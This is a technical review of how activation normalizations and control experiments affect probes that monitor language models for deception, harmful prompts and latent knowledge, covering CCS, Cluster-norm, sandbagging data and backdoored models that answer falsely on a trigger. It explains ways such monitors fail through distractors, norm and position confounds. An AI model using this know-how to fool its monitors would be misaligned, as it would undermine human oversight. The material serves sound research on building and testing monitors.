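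*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also examined whether the probes merely measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. The correlation between entropy and the probe scores was at most 0.454 in magnitude. Removing the part of the scores that entropy could predict changed AUROC by no more than 0.004, so entropy is a poor explanation for the probes' success on that data. Repeating the calculation with activation norm in place of entropy would be an easy and useful test.

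### Norm and anisotropy as causes of failure

None of these studies isolates activation norm as the cause of a supervised monitor's failure. That would require a probe that fails on raw activations and recovers when only vector length changes. Aparin and Gaintseva's comparison of raw and unit-length probes is the most relevant, but they did not check for failures when the data changed.

A small experiment by another independent researcher suggests that removing the norm is not enough to prevent such failures. The researcher trained probes on role-playing responses and tested them on 912 sandbagging and honest responses. The activations came from Llama 3.2 3B, which processed the responses but had not written them, and each averaged activation was scaled to unit length. The AUROC was 0.221 when the average covered the whole response and 0.577 when it covered only the last four tokens. Replacing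 every response with a fixed sentence that stated the chosen answer raised the first figure to 0.428 but lowered the second to 0.385, so whether the change of format helped depended on which tokens were averaged. Because the researcher scaled the vectors only after averaging, unusually long token vectors could still have influenced the result.

The evidence for anisotropy is somewhat better, at least for variance-sensitive methods. In the refusal experiment, a single high-variance direction seems to have accounted for most of the plain difference of means in two models. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, partly because a one-dimensional probe reached AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. Anisotropy may affect this conclusion too, because that probe used the first principal component, according to Papernotes. An ordinary linear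 probe also uses a single direction, and it reached at least 0.998 on the same clean data.

The low scores therefore show that the highest-variance direction detects deception poorly. This is unsurprising in Gemma 3, where Lee found a layer whose PC1 measured vector length. Better evidence against a universal deception direction is that probes trained on one kind of deception fail to transfer to others. Retraining at a layer suited to the new data did not fix this, so the choice of layer is unlikely to be the cause.

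## Normalizations and controls compared

No single normalization removes all three of norm growth, dominant directions and differences between layers, and each normalization can remove a signal that a monitor needs, so the right choice depends on the monitor. Every monitor also needs controls, because normalization usually leaves in place any confound that the model represents as a meaningful feature, such as an opinion quoted in the prompt.

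### Eight normalizations

In these formulas, h is an activation vector with d coordinates. The mean μ, the standard deviations σ, the covariance S and the principal components uᵢ come from calibration examples at the same layer.

| Normalization | Formula |
|---|---|
| Per-layer centering | h − μ |
| Standardization | (h − μ)/σ, coordinate by coordinate |
| Unit-length scaling | h/‖h‖ |
| The model's own normalization | γ ⊙ √d·h/‖h‖ (for RMSNorm) |
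| Removal of the top D components | (h − μ) − Σ (uᵢ·(h − μ))uᵢ, for i = 1 to D |
| Whitening with shrinkage | C^(−1/2)(h − μ), where C = (1 − a)S + a·v·I |
| Rank transformation | Replace hⱼ by the share of calibration examples whose coordinate j is at most hⱼ |
| Exclusion of special tokens | Drop listed tokens, or any token with ‖h‖ above k times the median norm |

Unit-length scaling and the model's own normalization need no calibration data, so unfamiliar prompts cannot invalidate their statistics. In the whitening formula, v is the average variance and a sets the shrinkage strength, as in Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting.

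The rank transformation limits the effect of extreme values because a massive activation counts no more than any other value above the calibration maximum. When applied to whole-layer scores, it also puts the layers on a common scale. However, with 200 calibration examples, it cannot distinguish a score just above the maximum from one ten times as high.

| Normalization | Removes | Leaves | Real signal it can destroy | Monitors that need it |
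|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer centering | Each layer's constant offset | Scale and dominant variance | Anything present in every calibration example | Cosine scores, PCA, pooled layers |
| Standardization | Layer scale, rogue dimensions | Dominant directions spread over many coordinates | The extra weight of a behavior that gives a coordinate its high variance | Penalized probes, joined layers |
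| Unit-length scaling | Each vector's length | Shared offset, dominant directions | A behavior that changes the length | Averages over tokens, PCA, clustering |
| The model's own normalization | Length, and some imbalance between coordinates | Layer identity, through γ | As above, plus coordinates where γ is small | Monitors meant to read what the next layer receives |
| Removal of top components | The highest-variance directions | Confounds with less variance | A behavior that lies along a top component | Similarity scores, unsupervised directions |
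| Whitening with shrinkage | Most differences in variance, most correlations | Confounds that vary little within a class | Weak signals, by amplifying noise | Anomaly detectors with many examples |
| Rank transformation | Extreme values | Correlations between coordinates | How extreme a value is | Detectors that combine unlike layer scores |
| Exclusion of special tokens | Massive activations at known tokens | Long vectors elsewhere | Information stored at those tokens | Averages over tokens, PCA, sparse autoencoders |

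Standardizing the same vectors can change one measurement a lot and another hardly at all. Houghton and colleagues split word representations into a part due to the word, a part due to its grammatical class and an interaction between the two. In Pythia-1.4B, the class direction accounted for 2.34% of the word part on raw vectors but only 0.55% on standardized ones. The interaction's share of the total barely changed, from 23.8% to 24.2%. In a model of similar size trained on much less text, standardization changed neither figure noticeably. Measurements of how much two directions overlap therefore seem especially sensitive to a few large coordinates.

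### Removing the top components

The usual source for removing top components is *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017), which covers older word representations, such as word2vec and GloVe, that give each word one fixed vector. The average vector in these sets was roughly a sixth to a half as long as a typical word vector, and a few directions held much of the remaining variance. Mu and Viswanath subtracted the average and then removed the top D components. Their rule of thumb was to set D to about d/100, where d is the number of coordinates, so they removed two or three components from 300-coordinate vectors.

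Agreement with human ratings of word similarity improved in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was GloVe on one set of ratings, where the score fell from 76.96 to 74.36. Neural text classifiers improved in 34 of 40 combinations of word vectors, dataset and architecture.

The top two components of the word vectors that Mu and Viswanath studied largely tracked word frequency. Frequency is a nuisance when comparing meanings, but it could be a useful signal for a monitor that looks for unusual wording. Their rule of thumb is to remove about one direction per 100 dimensions, which would be about 41 directions for a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates. There is little reason to trust the rule for residual streams, because Mu and Viswanath did not test contextual activations and the number of dominant directions differs greatly between current models.

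Earlier sections described cases in which a high-variance direction contains the signal a monitor needs, so removing that direction also removes the signal. Fitting the principal components only on harmless prompts lowers this risk, because the difference between harmful and harmless prompts then cannot contribute to the variance. In Llorente-Saguer's models, the first principal component of harmless prompts was about 82 degrees from the harm direction, so removing it would remove only cos²(82°), or about 2%, of the harm direction's squared length.

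### Four treatments of one dataset

This example uses eight vectors with three coordinates each. The first coordinate is 10 or 20 and accounts for most of the vector's length. The second is +2 or −2 and represents a distractor, such as an opinion quoted in the prompt. The third is +1 or −1 and represents the behavior. Every combination occurs once. The table shows each coordinate's share of the variance after four treatments.

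| Treatment | Length | Distractor | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | 83.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Standardization | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Unit-length scaling, then centering | 0.3% | 79.8% | 19.9% |
| Centering, then removing PC1 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The leading component follows length after centering, and the distractor after unit-length scaling or removal of PC1. Standardization gives all directions equal variance, so the leading component in a real sample would depend on chance. None of the treatments makes the behavior the leading component. A linear probe trained with labels separates the two behaviors perfectly after all four treatments, because the sign of the third coordinate never changes.

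To remove length, a researcher has to scale the vectors before centering them. Centering first turns them into (±5, ±2, ±1), which all have length √30. Scaling them to length 1 then changes only the units, so the original differences in length still account for 83.3% of the variance.

Removing two components would leave only the behavior here because the behavior has the least variance. If the behavior's values were +3 and −3, the same procedure would delete it and keep the distractor.

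### Contrast-consistent search and prominent distractors

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) ran into this problem on real models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced it as a way to find what a model knows without using labels or the model's own answers. CCS turns each yes–no question into a pair of texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". It centers the activations of the two groups separately, so that the last word alone no longer separates them. It then trains a linear probe, whose output p lies between 0 and 1, to minimize

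[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every answer a probability of 0.5.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a supervised probe. On one model, a prefix of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

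PCA on the differences within pairs did almost as well as CCS, at 70.1%. Burns and colleagues pointed out a weakness of relying on variance, which is that a network can stretch one direction and compensate in later layers without changing its behavior. They therefore tried a third method, which looks for a direction θ that splits the pair differences c into two tight groups:

minimize [Var(θ·c | θ·c < 0) + Var(θ·c | θ·c ≥ 0)] / Var(θ·c)

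This ratio does not depend on the scale of the direction. Its accuracy was 70.2%, so removing the dependence on scale made almost no difference on average.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the CCS objective does not single out knowledge. Let h be any property of the questions that takes the value 0 or 1. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of

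[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

Any such property therefore satisfies the objective perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, because the proof does not show that a linear probe can represent every such property or that training will find it.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews and read the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The accuracy of CCS, PCA and k-means at judging the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means identified the added word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. In another experiment, each prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion. The researchers noted that the probes might instead have detected whether the two sentiment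 words in the prompt matched.

The activations in these experiments had already gone through separate centering and scaling for the two answers, which did not remove the distractors. It may seem odd that an added word matters at all, since it appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel in their difference. It survives if it changes how the model represents the answer. Write the difference for a question with added word j as

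x⁺ − x⁻ = c + kⱼ + y·t

Here c is the usual effect of answering "Yes" instead of "No", y is +1 or −1 depending on the correct answer, t is the truth direction, and kⱼ is the change that word j makes to the answer's effect. With two equally common words, subtracting the overall mean leaves ±½(k₁ − k₂) + y·t. PCA then returns the direction of the longer term.

### Normalizing within clusters

If a researcher subtracts a separate mean for each word, kⱼ disappears and only y·t remains. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed a way to do this without knowing the groups in advance. Their method averages the two activations of each pair, clusters these averages, and then normalizes each cluster c separately:

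x̃⁺ = (x⁺ − μ(c)⁺)/σ(c)⁺

It does the same for x⁻ and trains CCS or PCA on the result. Clustering the pair averages is meant to preserve the truth signal. One text in each pair is true and the other false, so their components along the truth direction should cancel in the average.

The same idea works on the eight vectors above. After they are scaled to unit length, the behavior accounts for 20% of their variance. Subtracting from each vector the mean of those with the same distractor value raises that share to 72% and makes the behavior the leading component.

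Laurito and colleagues tested the method mainly on Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracies.

| Test | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster-norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words added | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion stated | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion stated | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| True and false claims, plain prompt | CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
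| True and false claims, "professor" prompt | CCS | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Cluster-norm recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the random words. It did not reduce the difference between the plain prompt and one that asks for the answers of a careful professor, because that difference does not come from a distractor that varies between questions, so there are no groups to normalize. For the same reason, the method cannot distinguish the model's own knowledge from the knowledge it represents a character as having.

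On Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, Cluster-norm did worse than ordinary normalization when the prompt stated Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues had also tested prompts whose worked examples only implied Alice's opinion, and almost half of their CCS probes predicted her opinion. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this on Mistral-7B, where ordinary CCS already did well. They suspected that the model was too small to represent the implied opinion prominently. Unsupervised probes may therefore be more vulnerable in larger models than these tests suggest.

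Two further limits follow from the method itself. The pair average still contains the question, and the text of a movie review expresses the very sentiment that the probe is supposed to find. Clusters could then form by sentiment, and the normalization would remove part of the signal. The same happens if a distractor tends to agree with the correct answer. If "Yes" is correct for a share q of the questions in a cluster, the variance of y that remains after centering is

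4q(1 − q)

This is 1 when q is 0.5, 0.36 when q is 0.9, and 0 when q is 1. The random words and Alice's stated opinions were independent of the answers, so these experiments did not test features that correlate with the answers. A character whose opinions are usually right would be a harder test.

### Controls and what counts as failure

Normalization cannot settle what a monitor detects, so researchers also compare monitors with controls that should fail. For probes, this practice goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. The paper defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0.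 A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy was weaker evidence about the representation.

The control also changed the comparison between layers. In ELMo, the first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes can identify individual words more easily in the first layer.

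Later researchers disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task gives "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is to memorize words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% accuracy on such a task with a method that was more selective than ordinary probes in its other tests. It therefore questioned the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone, since the representation may help by encoding the word's identity.

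Random labels are also a weak test for the confounds in safety monitors. A probe that detects only a final full stop could separate AdvBench from Alpaca and still fail on random labels, which would give it high selectivity. When a surface property predicts the label, high selectivity is therefore weaker evidence than Barez and colleagues suggest in describing it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. The controls below target particular surface properties.

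| Control | Procedure | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Surface baselines | Predict the label from the norm alone, then from text length and token position, using the same data splits | A baseline matches the monitor within sampling error, or the monitor falls to chance on inputs matched for that property |
| Layer number | Predict the label from the layer number. In pooled analyses, also predict the layer from the component or cluster | The layer number predicts the label, or the component predicts the layer better than the behavior |
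| Unit-length repeat | Scale every token's vector to length 1 before any averaging, then retrain | AUROC falls by more than it varies between training runs |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle labels within matched prompt families and retrain, many times | The real AUROC is not above 95% of the shuffled ones |
| Random directions | Score the inputs with 1,000 random directions, using the better sign of each | The monitor's direction is not above 95% of them |
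| Untrained model | Train the probe on the same architecture with random weights | The AUROC is close to that on the trained model |
| Separate calibration | Fit all means, components, clusters and thresholds without the test data | AUROC drops, or false positives on fresh data clearly exceed the target |
| Intervention | Turn activations toward the direction while keeping their norm | The behavior changes no more than with a random turn of the same size |

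The cutoffs in the table are conventions. A surface baseline that beats chance does not by itself count as a failure, because a behavior can itself change the length of a text. The baseline should allow for curved relationships, for example by including the logarithm of the norm and its square, since harmful prompts may have unusually long vectors at one layer and unusually short ones at another. With 100 examples per class, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 when the true value is 0.5, so small studies can rule out only large effects.

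The layer-number test matters only when the two classes come from different layers, or when PCA or clustering runs on vectors pooled across layers.

**Position and matched labels.** Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used a position control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted each one into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. Some insertions produced the correct answer, and probes predicted which ones would with an average AUROC of 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B over 25 tasks.

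Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing position. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran two controls for this. When they gave all activations at the same position one random label, the average AUROC was about 0.61 and 0.60, so the probes could recover position to some extent. When they instead shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, the average was 0.55 and 0.53. Position alone predicted success only slightly, so most of the probes' accuracy came from something else. On a causal-judgement task in Qwen, however, the real probe reached only 0.52 and did no better than the random-label control.

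Houghton and colleagues shuffled labels within each word for a similar reason. They removed the direction common to all nouns and verbs, then tested whether a probe could distinguish noun uses from verb uses of the same word. The probe was 94% accurate on Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50% after shuffling, so word identity cannot explain the result.

Shuffling within families works only if each family contains both labels and nothing else separates them. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) studied models trained to answer falsely when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an informal greeting. Each question appeared with and without the trigger, which controls for topic. But the trigger still predicts the false answers, so an activation monitor tested on such pairs could detect the greeting instead of the falsehood. Running the same prompts through a version of the model without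 the backdoor would test for this, because a monitor that still separated them would be detecting the trigger.

Random directions are a stricter baseline than they may seem, because their scores include whatever confound the dominant direction carries. The score along a random unit vector w has variance Σ wᵢ²λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. If PC1 holds 99% of the variance, more than 90% of the variance in most random scores comes from PC1. PC1 of harmless prompts would probably fail this control in Llorente-Saguer's April study, where it barely beat a single random direction.

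Measurements of overlap between directions also need a random baseline. Houghton and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.55% between the word part and the class direction, but this was 11 times the overlap they got from random directions.

The untrained-model control checks whether a probe can read the label from surface text, because an untrained model's activations still depend on which tokens the prompt contains. But untrained models lack the steep norm growth and dominant PC1 that develop during training, so passing this control is no evidence that the monitor is free of those two confounds.

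Some published evaluations use statistics that a deployed monitor would not have. Laurito and colleagues normalized their test data with the test set's own means, as Burns and colleagues did in the original CCS work, but a deployed monitor often has to score one prompt at a time. Burns and colleagues also chose whichever labelling of the two groups gave the higher accuracy on the test set. With 400 test questions, this raises the expected accuracy of random guessing only from 50% to about 52%, but the effect is larger for smaller test sets.

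Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided both problems. They computed means and standard deviations from only the training examples and put all activations from each question in the same fold. They also chose the ridge penalty without using the fold they were scoring.

For a threshold, the test is whether the false-positive rate holds on n fresh harmless examples. If the true rate is α, the measured rate has a standard error of

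√(α(1 − α)/n)

With a target rate of 1% and 1,000 fresh examples, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so a measured rate of 2% would be a clear failure.

**Intervention.** Keeping the norm fixed shows whether direction alone affects the model. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas computed the average of the activations that had produced the correct answer and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then turned the last activation of the direct-answer prompt, z, to point along the resulting vector v:

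z ← ‖z‖·v/‖v‖

Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% on Llama and from 52% to 86% on Qwen. Turning z toward the average of the unsuccessful activations instead lowered accuracy to 9% on Llama and 16% on Qwen. Both averages came from the same text and layer, and the norm of z stayed the same, so a difference in norm cannot explain the contrast. However, building v required knowing the correct answer to each question, and a single direction averaged over a whole task left accuracy at 46% on Llama and 50% on Qwen. The experiment is good evidence that the direction of an activation can change the answer, but it did not yield a general direction for correctness.

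A monitor can be useful even if it fails the intervention test, because an activation can reveal a behavior without causing it. The test is needed only to support a claim that the model uses the direction.

### Minimum sets for three designs

A single-layer supervised probe should use coordinates standardized with training statistics and a penalty chosen on separate folds. If it averages over tokens, it should exclude special tokens or scale each token's vector to length 1 before averaging. The controls should include the norm, length and position baselines, a repeat on unit-length vectors, and a run with labels shuffled within matched families. The probe should also be tested on harmless and harmful prompts from collections not used in training, with detection reported at a low false-positive rate.

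The case for standardization is mostly algebraic, since a ridge penalty favors coordinates with high variance. Mehrafarin and Konstas give this reason but do not report a comparison with raw activations. The case for scaling tokens before averaging is also algebraic. Experiments support the surface baselines and the new data collections, since earlier probes failed when punctuation, personas or writing style changed. For deception, the new data should include models trained to deceive as well as models told to lie. Asad and colleagues cite a finding that activation detectors get substantially worse when moved from models told to lie to models trained to deceive.

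An **all-layer detector** can either join the vectors from every layer, after centering and scaling each layer, or combine the scores of separate probes trained on each layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues built detectors of both types. The surface baseline should include text length and the norms from all L layers together, because the pattern of norm growth across layers could separate two classes even if no single norm does. The detector also needs fresh harmless examples to check its threshold, and a comparison with the best single layer to show that the extra layers help.

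The scaling recommendation rests on algebra, since none of the detectors described above comes with a test that changes only its layer scaling. In experiments, reading all layers instead of one helped Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting greatly on one model and very little on three others.

For an unsupervised direction, researchers should exclude unusually long vectors, scale the rest to length 1 and then center them. They should report how strongly the direction's score correlates with norm, position and text length, and with layer number if the analysis pools layers. They should also compare the direction with random ones and repeat any training that starts from random weights. Then they should add an irrelevant feature to half of the prompts, as Farquhar and colleagues did with "Banana" and "Shed". The direction fails if its score tracks the added feature instead of the behavior.

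Experiments support most of these steps. Unit-length scaling sharply reduced PC1's share of the variance in Gemma 3, and excluding long vectors removed the dominant direction at one layer of Qwen3-8B. Algebra is the basis for the order of scaling and centering, and for the warning that Cluster-norm can delete a signal when answers are unbalanced within clusters. The researcher needs some labelled examples to check that balance, to set the sign of the direction, and to find out whether the direction tracks the behavior at all. With around a hundred labelled examples per class, a supervised probe is usually the better choice.
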